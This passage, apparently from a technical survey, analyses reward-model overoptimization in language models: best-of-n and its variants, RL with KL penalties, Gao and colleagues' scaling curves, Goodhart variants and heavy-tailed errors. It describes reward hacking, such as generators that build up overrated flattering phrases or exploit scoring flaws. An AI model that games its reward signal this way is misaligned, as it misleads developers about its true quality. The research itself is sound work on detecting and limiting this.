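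The other term, √(n × ε²), grows with n. Picking the best of n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so the average squared error among returned answers is at most n × ε², and the average error is at most the square root of that. With ε² = 0.0001, the limit is 0.04 for n = 16 and 0.32 for n = 1,000. At n = 10,000 it reaches 1, the whole range of the scale.

A low average error can hide this problem. Suppose the preference model is exactly right except about one answer in 10,000, which is worthless but gets a perfect score. The average squared error is only 0.0001. If no other answer scores as high, best-of-16 returns the worthless answer 0.16% of the time and best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which regret grows about as fast as the bound of √(n × ε²).

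Increasing the number of candidates therefore helps find good answers but also increases exposure to errors. In the worst case, even the ideal n leaves regret proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves regret proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and the effect of coverage. The disadvantage mostly disappears when matching the better distribution doesn't require making any single answer much more likely. This is typically true of problems with right and wrong answers, such as those in GSM8K.

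### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, which separates the number of draws from the strength of selection. It works as follows:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Choose a cutoff λ so that the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the candidates is 1. The developer sets β, and a larger β makes selection gentler.
3. Give each candidate the weight max(0, (score − λ)/β). Calculate the largest possible weight, M, by putting the maximum possible score into the same formula.
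4. Go through a set of N candidates one at a time and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by M. Return the first one accepted. If the system accepts none, return one further draw.

Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β = 0.02. The cutoff is then 0.8 and M is 10. The system vetoes everything below 0.8, makes an answer scoring 0.9 five times as likely as before, and makes one with a perfect score ten times as likely. It accepts one candidate in ten on average.

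Raising N from 100 to 100,000 in this example leaves the cap at 10. The system estimates the cutoff more accurately and is less likely to run out of candidates, but it doesn't select more aggressively. However large N is, the worthless answer from the previous example would appear at most 0.1% of the time, apart from small errors in estimating the cutoff.

The method combines a veto with a mild preference for higher scores. Unlike ordinary best-of-n, it uses rejection sampling in the original statistical sense. Its linear weights maximize the average score minus a penalty on the chi-squared divergence. This divergence averages the squared changes in relative probability, so it penalizes large increases for rare answers more heavily than KL divergence does. A KL penalty would produce exponential weights, and rejection sampling could then require exponentially many draws.

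With the right β, the method's regret matches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor. The right β depends on ε and C, which developers usually don't know and would have to approximate by tuning. The guarantee only sets a floor on quality, so for a fixed β, quality that starts above the floor can still fall toward it as N grows.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from Microsoft, and four preference models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer, with a budget of 8,192 candidates. The margins of error are about one point.

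| Preference model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The new method helped most with the weakest preference model, where best-of-n made answers worse than no selection. Even there it mainly prevented harm, since its 0.9% gain is within the margin of error. It had no advantage with the two largest preference models.

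The comparison also favors InferenceTimePessimism somewhat, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but left n at 8,192 for best-of-n. A developer who had stopped at a smaller n would have avoided much of the loss with OASST. The method's practical value depends on how hard it is to choose the right n, especially since that n can differ from prompt to prompt.

### The case for ordinary best-of-n

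Adam Block, one of the researchers behind InferenceTimePessimism, later co-wrote a partial defence of best-of-n, the simpler method. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) note that well-tuned best-of-n mostly outperformed InferenceTimePessimism in the earlier experiments, either in quality or in the number of samples needed. They argue that the earlier theory measured the wrong things.

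Sriraman and Block first object to squared error because multiplying every score by ten can change it enormously without changing which candidate wins. They instead measure how often the preference model's ranking of two typical answers differs from their ranking by true quality. They also replace average quality with the win rate, which is how often the selected answer beats a fresh draw from the generator. Both measures depend only on rankings, as do best-of-n and the comparisons that developers use to train preference models.

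On these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal in both quality and number of draws, while InferenceTimePessimism can do arbitrarily worse. But too large an n leads to overoptimization. Sriraman and Block therefore add a version that penalizes a distribution based on how much probability it gives answers in excess of M times their reference probability. This version keeps the optimal win rate, doesn't get worse as n grows, and takes little more compute than best-of-n.

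Which analysis applies depends on how much harm a bad answer can do. A win rate counts a dangerous answer as one loss, the same as a slightly clumsy one, which is reasonable for comparing chatbots on everyday questions. It seems a poor measure when the main worry is rare, severe harm. Sriraman and Block also show that a low rate of ranking errors doesn't guarantee a small loss in average true quality.

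### Softer and sequential choices

Soft best-of-n also draws n candidates, but picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is zero, every candidate has the same chance, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. For the four answers in Lambert's example, which scored 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, a λ of 5 gives chances of about 67%, 25%, 5% and 3%. Soft best-of-n takes the same amount of compute as best-of-n because only the final choice changes.

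Soft best-of-n also caps how much more likely any answer can become, and the cap doesn't depend on n. If scores run from 0 to 1, the cap is a factor of e^λ, which is about 148 for λ = 5. But soft best-of-n never rules out a low-scoring candidate, so it doesn't work as a veto.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use soft best-of-n to limit overoptimization and propose a variant, Best-of-Poisson, with only one setting to tune. It draws one candidate plus a Poisson-distributed number with mean μ, for an average of μ + 1, and returns the best. For evenly spread scores, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the average score it achieves. The distribution that reaches this minimum is the one that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for, so developers could use Best-of-Poisson to preview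 different penalties without training a new generator for each.

Khalaf and colleagues offer HedgeTune, an algorithm for choosing the setting, which looks for the point where true quality peaks. It needs a sample of answers with both preference-model scores and true quality ratings, so developers have to pay for some trustworthy labels. HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger.

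The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too general. Suppose the good answers are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles by score, plus the top 0.1%, and all others are bad. A single draw is good 40% of the time, best-of-4 60%, best-of-50 about 5%, and best-of-5,000 over 99%. Real preference models may rarely have errors like this, but finding one peak doesn't prove there are no others.

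The method in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) changes how candidates are generated but still returns the highest-scoring one. It draws answers one at a time and adds each answer that scores above a threshold to the prompt, so that later draws can imitate it. The paper treats a language model as a mixture of different ways of answering, in which good examples in the prompt shift the model towards the better ones.

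Suppose 1% of the mixture answers a hard question correctly 10% of the time and the rest does so 0.1% of the time. Finding a correct answer takes about 500 independent draws on average, but only about 10 once the examples have shifted the model fully to the better way of answering. Yu and colleagues prove that such filtering can beat independent sampling with the same number of draws, and they report consistent gains across several benchmarks and language models. The draws must run in sequence, though, and the prompt grows as answers accumulate.

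The theory assumes the system can observe the true reward, so it doesn't cover errors in the preference model. If a disguised answer passes the threshold, it becomes an example for every later draw. The n-fold cap relative to the original generator also no longer holds, because each accepted answer changes the distribution of the next one.

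## Measured overoptimization: best-of-n compared with reinforcement learning

To compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, researchers optimize the same preference model both ways and check the results against a separate measure of quality.

### The objective and its optimum

Developers who use reinforcement learning usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference distribution p. If π is the distribution of the trained generator's answers, they try to maximize

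(average score under π) − τ × (KL divergence of π from p).

The number τ sets the strength of the penalty. (Papers usually call it β or λ.)

The best possible π has an exact formula. If s(y) is the score of answer y, the optimum is

π*(y) = p(y) × e^(s(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this formula for s(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes τ × ln Z minus τ times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

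In the earlier example, one in a hundred of the generator's answers is flashy, with a true quality of 3 but a score of 6, and the rest correctly score 5. The optimal generator gives flashy answers 2.7% of the time when τ = 1, 60% when τ = 0.2, and 99.6% when τ = 0.1. Average true quality falls from 4.95 to 3.80 to 3.01, while the average score rises.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) attribute this sensitivity to an exponential term in the formula. Overrating an answer multiplies its weight by e^(error/τ). The flashy answer is overrated by 3 points, so its weight is multiplied by about 20 at τ = 1 and 3.3 million at τ = 0.2. Halving τ squares this factor, whereas doubling n in best-of-n at most doubles the cap on how much more likely an answer can become.

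### Why training can go further than sampling

Nobody can score every possible answer to compute π*, so developers approximate it by training the generator. One standard algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each step, the generator answers a batch of prompts and the preference model scores the answers. PPO then adjusts the generator to raise the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lower the probability of the others, within a limit on how much the generator can change at once. The adjusted generator answers the next batch.

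Through repeated updates, reinforcement learning can build up an answer that best-of-n would almost never sample, if partial versions of that answer appear often enough to be rewarded.

Suppose a preference model slightly overrates each of ten flattering phrases, and each phrase independently appears in 1% of the original answers. Only one answer in 10^20 contains all ten, so in practice best-of-n won't find one. But about one answer in ten contains at least one of the phrases, which is enough for reinforcement learning to make each phrase more common. Once each phrase appears in half of the answers, about one answer in a thousand contains all ten. Once each appears in 90% of answers, about a third contain all ten. The generator is then 38 nats from the reference distribution, and best-of-n would need about 10^17 candidates to move that far.

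In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas for best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n.

Samples from the original generator are therefore a poor guide to what training will do. *SimHack* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a generator raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. It records the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. A generator that starts with a higher rate of hacking can take substantially longer to reach that point. Changing the training prompts, the learning rate or the number of answers sampled also changed the results markedly, even with the same starting generator. The effects of best-of-n or a veto are easier to predict because a developer can apply either one to a large sample of existing answers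 and count the errors, unless they are too rare to appear in the sample.

### The founding experiment

Measuring overoptimization with human judges is expensive because the effects can be small and each curve needs many measurements. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter preference model as the judge and treated its scores as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they marked the one that this "gold" model scored higher as preferred. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller preference models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

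They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n with n up to 60,000, and scored the answers with the gold model. Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 selected "A sponge". Best-of-100 selected a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Best-of-1,000 selected the same sentence. Best-of-30,000 selected a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge.

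Results on individual questions are noisy, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions. The pothole example also shows a limit of the method, since the gold model makes mistakes and the experiment treats them as correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, so optimizing against a proxy trained on human labels could go wrong in ways that these curves don't capture.

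### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows simple formulas in d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score is scaled so that zero is the original generator's average and one unit is one standard deviation. They fitted α and β separately for each method. The last three rows of the table follow from the formulas in the first row.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
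|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d × (α − β × d) | d × (α − β × ln d) |
| d at the peak | α / (2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α² / (4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| d at which the whole gain is lost | α / β | e^(α/β) |

For best-of-n, α is the rate at which the gold score first rises, and β determines how quickly further optimization erodes the gain. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β). Putting that value back into the formula gives a peak height of α²/(4β). (One chart caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is where the peak lies, not how high it is.)

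Suppose, purely for illustration, that α is 0.6 and β is 0.15. The gold score then peaks at d = 2 (4 nats, or about 150 candidates), 0.6 standard deviations above the original generator. The gain disappears at d = 4 (16 nats, or about 24 million candidates). A developer who used a few hundred candidates instead of 150 would lose very little, because the curve is flat near its peak.

The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold for very small changes. In this formula, α is the predicted gold score at a KL divergence of one nat. Because ln d grows more slowly than d, the gold score declines more gradually after its peak than it does with best-of-n. From the peak, the KL divergence must grow about 7.4-fold before reinforcement learning loses its whole gain, compared with fourfold for best-of-n.

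The evidence for the best-of-n formula is fairly strong for a curve chosen by trial and error. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They are less sure about extrapolating to more capable systems, which might deliberately manipulate the preference model.

Larger proxies allowed more optimization before the gold score fell. In the reinforcement learning runs, the same α fit proxies of every size, while β shrank as the proxies grew. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Increasing the data from 2,000 comparisons to 8,000 improved the proxies, but making four passes over the same 2,000 did not.

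A generator with six billion parameters started with better answers than the smaller one and gained less from optimization, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### Comparing the two methods

Best-of-n both raised the gold score and began to lower it at smaller KL divergences than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence to get the same effect, presumably because much of the change it made to the generator had little to do with the score.

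KL divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing the two methods. If best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, a developer cannot conclude that reinforcement learning should stop there too. A smaller divergence also doesn't make best-of-n a weaker form of optimization, because it changes the score more per nat.

Gao and colleagues also compared the methods at equal proxy scores and found them much more similar. Reinforcement learning initially needed a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but it peaked at a higher gold score. On this measure, a developer who knew exactly when to stop optimizing would have done better with reinforcement learning.

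Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, but did not measurably raise the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the generator had moved, regardless of the penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle earlier, much like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings, and they ran their other PPO experiments without a penalty.

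Both methods maximize the proxy's score and both eventually made answers worse, so the experiment doesn't show that selection is safer than training. Khalaf and colleagues likewise found that true reward under best-of-n eventually fell as n grew, and that the size of the fall depended on how badly the proxy disagreed with the gold model.

The experiment doesn't test a veto with a fixed threshold. The best-of-n formula can't be applied to a veto just by plugging in the veto's KL divergence, because KL divergence alone doesn't determine the gold score. A direct test would filter the same answers at several thresholds and report the gold score, acceptance rate and false accepts at each threshold.

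### Newer head-to-head results

Monteiro Paes and colleagues, at Apple, repeated part of the comparison with newer algorithms. Using only samples from the original generator, they calculated the highest average score any method could reach at each KL divergence. They compared this limit with the results of best-of-n, PPO and GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and answering harmful prompts safely with a 7-billion-parameter one.

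Best-of-n stayed close to the limit for n up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO remained well below it, even though the researchers reported only the best run from an extensive search over training settings. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that earlier work also found that best-of-n often had a higher win rate than reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence. Because best-of-n nearly reaches the optimum of the objective, the gap in Gao and colleagues' results seems to come from the training algorithms rather than the objective.

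However, Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the same score they optimized, so their experiment shows how efficiently each method raises a score but not how much damage it does. If the preference model is wrong, the more efficient method also reaches the model's errors at a smaller KL divergence.

The methods also differ in what they need from a preference model. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether preference models rank answers correctly, compared the models' scores with their performance in best-of-16 and PPO. The correlation for best-of-16 was 0.87 across 113 preference models. Benchmark scores predicted PPO results much less well. Among the 17 preference models tested with PPO, all those with decent scores gave similar results, unless they came from a different base model than the generator or had learned from different kinds of prompts. In those cases performance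 dropped sharply, and some of the highest-scoring preference models often failed to improve the generator.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer part of the explanation. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the candidates, but reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the differences between their scores. If a preference model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers that a generator is likely to produce, training barely progresses, even if the ranking is perfect. They prove a lower bound on training time that grows as the variance of the scores shrinks. Reducing the variance a thousandfold raises that bound about tenfold.

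The same preference model can spread its scores widely across one generator's answers and narrowly across another's. When the spread is small, training can start slowly. In some experiments, training on an imperfect proxy with a larger spread of scores worked better than training on the true reward. A slow start is a different problem from overoptimization, but it means that a developer may learn little from a short training run about how good the preference model is.

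### Replications of the rise and fall

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reproduces the central pattern with judge models that give verdicts in words instead of numerical scores. Generators trained against judges with 1.7 billion parameters all ended up with very high rewards. But a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, eventually gave very low ratings to the generators trained with non-reasoning judges. Its ratings of generators trained with judges that reasoned before answering peaked higher and then still declined, though less severely.

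*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found nearly the opposite about reasoning. Its generators wrote stories and learned through online DPO, in which a judge repeatedly chooses between two answers from the current generator. A 32-billion-parameter model supplied the gold ratings, which are calculated from pairwise comparisons, as in chess. In seven of eight matched comparisons, judges that gave only a verdict led to a higher peak gold rating than judges that reasoned first. With one reasoning judge, the generator's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 it reached with an off-the-shelf judge. The gold model also gave only verdicts, which the researchers say may have favoured judges like it.

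The same experiments cast doubt on Gao and colleagues' finding that the generator's size hardly affects when quality peaks. With a reasoning judge, quality peaked around step 320 for a generator with four billion parameters and around step 130 for one with eight billion. Training steps and KL divergence are different measures, so the results don't strictly conflict, but a larger generator may find a judge's weaknesses with less training.

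A high gold rating also did not guarantee good writing. In one run with a verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories from the generator's best-rated stage opened with the same line. A person reading a single story might not object, and a judge that is given only two stories at a time cannot measure how often a line recurs.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* also gives a reason not to assume that less optimization is always better. When the researchers loosened the constraint to stay near the reference distribution 50-fold, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. Those runs used a verdict-only judge, and they ended after 260 steps, so they may have stopped before the decline.

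Developers might avoid the fall by collecting new judgements as the generator changes. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new preference model for each, would add β × d × ln k to the final gold score. Under this formula, two rounds give half the benefit of four. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the idea with a 410-million-parameter generator, smaller preference models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimization tended to decrease over four rounds but never disappeared, and most methods gained little after the third round. Training each new preference model on the judgements from all rounds worked much better than using only those from the latest round.

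Starting each round from the original generator was reliable, but generators that carried over parameters from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimization, even with a better preference model. Best-of-n avoids this problem because replacing the preference model removes the old one's influence on the next answer.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) complicates the comparison between the KL penalty and early stopping. It tests periodic resets, which replace the reference distribution with the current generator during training. In theory, a KL penalty of 0.3 with five resets leads to the same optimum as a penalty of 0.06 with none. The two runs reached similar proxy scores, but the run with resets had a clearly higher gold score. The gold score can therefore depend on the path training takes as well as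 on the proxy score it reaches.

That advantage was not consistent. In a separate test with early stopping, resets gave a higher win rate than an ordinary KL penalty in only one of three runs. Gradient regularization, which penalizes large gradients instead of distance from a reference, beat the ordinary penalty in all three, by about two to three percentage points.

### How far the data allow a developer to push

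Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. In September 2026 Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They argue that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the preference model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of ln M and K is smaller limits the gain.

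Their proof treats the true quality of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. Shifting the average of a normal distribution by x standard deviations takes at least x²/2 nats, so K nats allow a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations. This gives the square-root growth that Gao and colleagues saw early in their curves.

The other limit comes from the amount of comparison data. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, and in this model they provide no information about any others. A developer can at best pick the best compared answer that suits the prompt. If a fraction p of all answers suits a given prompt, there are about 2pM to choose from. The best of N normal draws is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, so the gain grows only with the square root of ln(pM).

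The paper describes a procedure that developers can use to come close to these limits. It compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, which ranks them all. For each prompt, it draws about e^K suitable answers at random and returns the highest-ranked one, which amounts to best-of-n with n = e^K. When K and the amount of data are both large, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. Noisy labels don't change the form of the law, although it may take more comparisons before the law holds.

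The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, for up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on datasets ranging from 600 comparisons to the full set, then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score at any n.

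For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, one in √M 80.3% and a straight line 57.1%. The data clearly rule out the two faster-growing curves but can't distinguish √(ln M) from ln M for this proxy. With noisy labels, which reversed about a third of the judgements, ln M fitted slightly better. √(ln M) fitted better for the larger proxies, and the differences were statistically significant when the labels had no noise. Each fit used only ten trained proxies, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the slow growth.

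If the law holds, extra data allow only a little more optimization. Doubling the number of comparisons, M, raises the useful KL budget by ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. For best-of-n, n can therefore grow at most in proportion to M. If gains were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise them by about 40%, and another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would add only about 22% more.

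A developer can't use the law to choose n or K, because the right values depend on p and other constants that nobody knows in advance. It is more useful as a warning against increasing K without collecting more data. The assumption that comparisons reveal nothing about other answers is also pessimistic, because preference models are meant to generalize. The good fit suggests that the theoretical model is still partly right, but a preference model that generalized much better might follow a different curve.

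Aouad and his co-authors describe the law as robust to the choice of optimization procedure, but they tested only two closely related procedures, best-of-n and exponential tilting, which amounts to soft best-of-n over the 8,192 sampled answers. Both choose among answers that the original generator already produced, so neither can make an answer more than 8,192 times as likely as it was in the sample, or move more than about 9 nats from the sample's distribution. They leave policy training to future work, so they haven't yet shown that reinforcement learning follows the same law.

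Reinforcement learning could behave quite differently from best-of-n once it leaves the range of the original samples. If a score were pure noise, best-of-n would return a random answer from the original generator, and average quality would stay the same. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes what a more powerful optimizer might do with an equally meaningless objective. A robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, but a superintelligent robot maximizing a random function of its camera images would rearrange the world to produce the highest-scoring images. Reinforcement learning on today's language models is far from that extreme, but the ten-phrase example shows that it can move beyond the original samples, which keep best-of-n close to ordinary answers.

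## Which errors harm a veto and which harm a target

A veto uses a score only to decide whether an answer falls above or below a threshold. An error harms it only by moving an answer across the threshold, and the harm depends on how often the generator gives that answer. Underrating a terrible answer does no harm, since the veto rejects it either way. A target depends on which answers score highest, so errors among the top-scoring answers matter even when those answers are rare, and errors further down matter much less.

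The table shows six answers to one prompt, scored by two preference models. Answers with a true quality of 5 or more are acceptable, and the veto's threshold is also 5.

| Answer | True quality | Scores suited to a veto | Scores suited to a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both models rank 12 of the 15 pairs correctly, and their average squared errors are equal. The veto-suited model passes exactly the acceptable answers, but maximizing its score selects C, the worst acceptable answer. The target-suited model ranks the best answer first, but as a veto it wrongly passes E and blocks C. A benchmark that reported only average accuracy would give both models the same score.

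### Errors among the best answers

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate how much the location of errors matters in reinforcement learning. They assume that true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that the preference model shuffles these values, and that training reaches the optimum for its KL penalty. The KL divergence then depends only on the penalty strength τ, so they can compare different errors at the same divergence.

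The next table uses their formula with τ = 0.1, which gives a divergence of 1.3 nats. It also includes a veto that blocks the lowest-scoring quarter of answers. Reversing the order within either the top or bottom half of answers misranks a quarter of all pairs.

| Preference model | Average quality after the veto | Average quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ranking | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Best half in reverse order | 0.63 | 0.60 |
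| Worst half in reverse order | 0.54 | 0.90 |

The calculation leaves out an important kind of error because it assumes the score depends only on true quality. Under that assumption, two equally good answers always get the same score, and a flashy bad answer can't outscore an equally bad plain one.

It is also hard to train a preference model to judge excellent answers accurately, because the generator rarely produces any for people to compare. Developers can use answers from stronger models, but a preference model trained on them may learn superficial features of those models' writing. Zhang and colleagues instead had GPT-4.1 write a rubric of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt and refine it by comparing strong answers.

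The first rubrics agreed with the judge on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so 40.3% is not necessarily worse than guessing. Refining the rubrics on four pairs of very good answers raised agreement on the stronger model's pairs to 49.2%. In a medical test, the trained generator's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 21.7% with the first rubrics to 31.4% with the refined ones. Overoptimization also began later when the refinement used varied, very good answers. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method tracks human preferences.

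### Regressional Goodhart

Even errors that have nothing to do with quality make high scores misleading. Suppose that

score = V + X,

where V is true quality and X is independent noise. A high score usually means that V is high, but also that X is high. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this regressional Goodhart. They describe it with a threshold rather than a maximum, so it applies to a veto too.

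If V and X are both normally distributed with mean zero, the average true quality of answers with score s is

s × variance of V / (variance of V + variance of X).

When true quality and the preference model's error have equal variances, answers that score 4 have an average true quality of 2. If both variances are 1, answers that pass a threshold of zero have an average score of 1.13 and an average true quality of 0.56. Best-of-1,000 selects answers with an average score of 4.58 and an average true quality of 2.29. With a perfect preference model, the selected answers would have an average true quality of 3.24.

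Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls this the most benign form of Goodhart's law. The highest-scoring answer is still the best choice on average, although it is worse than its score suggests. Developers using a veto need more care because they have to choose a threshold. In this example, they have to set the threshold at 2 to block answers whose expected quality is below 1.

### Heavy-tailed errors

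The reassuring result for normal noise depends on large errors becoming rare quickly. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. When error is heavy-tailed and true quality isn't, an extremely high score is almost always due to a huge error.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a KL penalty can fail to protect against overoptimization. Suppose the average score is zero and the share of outputs scoring above t is 1/t³. Training could raise the probability of those outputs to 10/t and leave the relative odds of all others unchanged. The average score would rise by roughly 10 or more, because those outputs would contribute at least t × 10/t = 10 to it.

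With t = 1,000, this change affects 1% of outputs and adds 0.15 nats of KL divergence. With t = 1,000,000, it affects one output in 100,000 and adds 0.0003 nats. If the share of outputs above t fell as e^(−t) instead, the added KL divergence would stay close to 10 nats, however large t was.

A generator can therefore reach any average score with almost no increase in KL divergence, while nearly all its outputs and its average true quality stay the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They add that other kinds of generators can also score highly, and that whether training finds one of this kind depends on how the training proceeds.

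The trick requires making a few outputs much more likely, by a factor of ten million when t = 1,000, which a veto with an ordinary acceptance rate can't do. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes penalizing Rényi divergence, which counts large increases in probability more heavily than KL divergence does. The paper proves that a given Rényi divergence limits how far the average score can rise. The theorem covers some heavy-tailed scores, but not ones whose tails fall as slowly as 1/t³.

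### Why raising a veto's threshold can backfire

Kwa and colleagues also study a system that keeps only outputs scoring at least t, which is a veto with redraws. They assume that true quality V and error X are independent. If X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average true quality of accepted outputs approaches that of the unfiltered generator as t grows. If large errors are rarer than under any exponential distribution and true quality has no upper limit, the average rises without limit.

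The table compares the two cases. True quality and the normal error each have a standard deviation of 1. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Threshold | Average true quality, normal error | Average true quality, heavy-tailed error | Acceptance rate, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.91 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.30 | 0.11% |
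| 100 | 50 | 0.03 | 0.0001% |

Under heavy-tailed error, a veto threshold of 3 works reasonably well, but a threshold of 10 discards almost everything and still leaves worse answers than a threshold of zero. The veto is safer than a target here only if its threshold is moderate.

Many tasks have a maximum possible quality, such as those with a correct answer. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to such tasks under best-of-n selection. With independent normal error, quality approaches the maximum as n grows. With Laplace error, whose tails fall exponentially, quality levels off below the maximum. With heavier tails, quality eventually falls back to that of a single draw.

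### When errors depend on quality

The theorems about thresholds assume that error and quality are independent. So does the theorem that, with light-tailed error, relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. The proof that a KL penalty can fail doesn't make this assumption. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real preference models seem to violate the independence assumption.

They give an example where light-tailed error isn't enough. True quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Answers with quality between −1 and 1 get large normal errors, and the preference model scores all others perfectly. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the mediocre group. As the threshold rises, average quality levels off at 1, the top of that group. (The paper gives the limit as zero, but even within the group, the better answers are more likely to reach a very high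 score.)

A bigger spread among wrong answers is enough to cause trouble. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers right and wrong answers whose scores follow two normal distributions. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n first improves and then gets worse. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at about

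n = e^(gap between the means² / (2 × gap between the standard deviations²)).

Suppose right answers have a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The formula then gives n ≈ 7, or n ≈ 3,000 if the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5 instead. The formula is only a rough guide to the best n, partly because it ignores how common right answers are.

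The same scores make a decent veto if the threshold is low. At a threshold of 1, the veto passes 84% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones. At a threshold of 6, it passes 0.003% of right answers and 0.13% of wrong ones, so it selects for wrong answers.

### Evidence from real preference models

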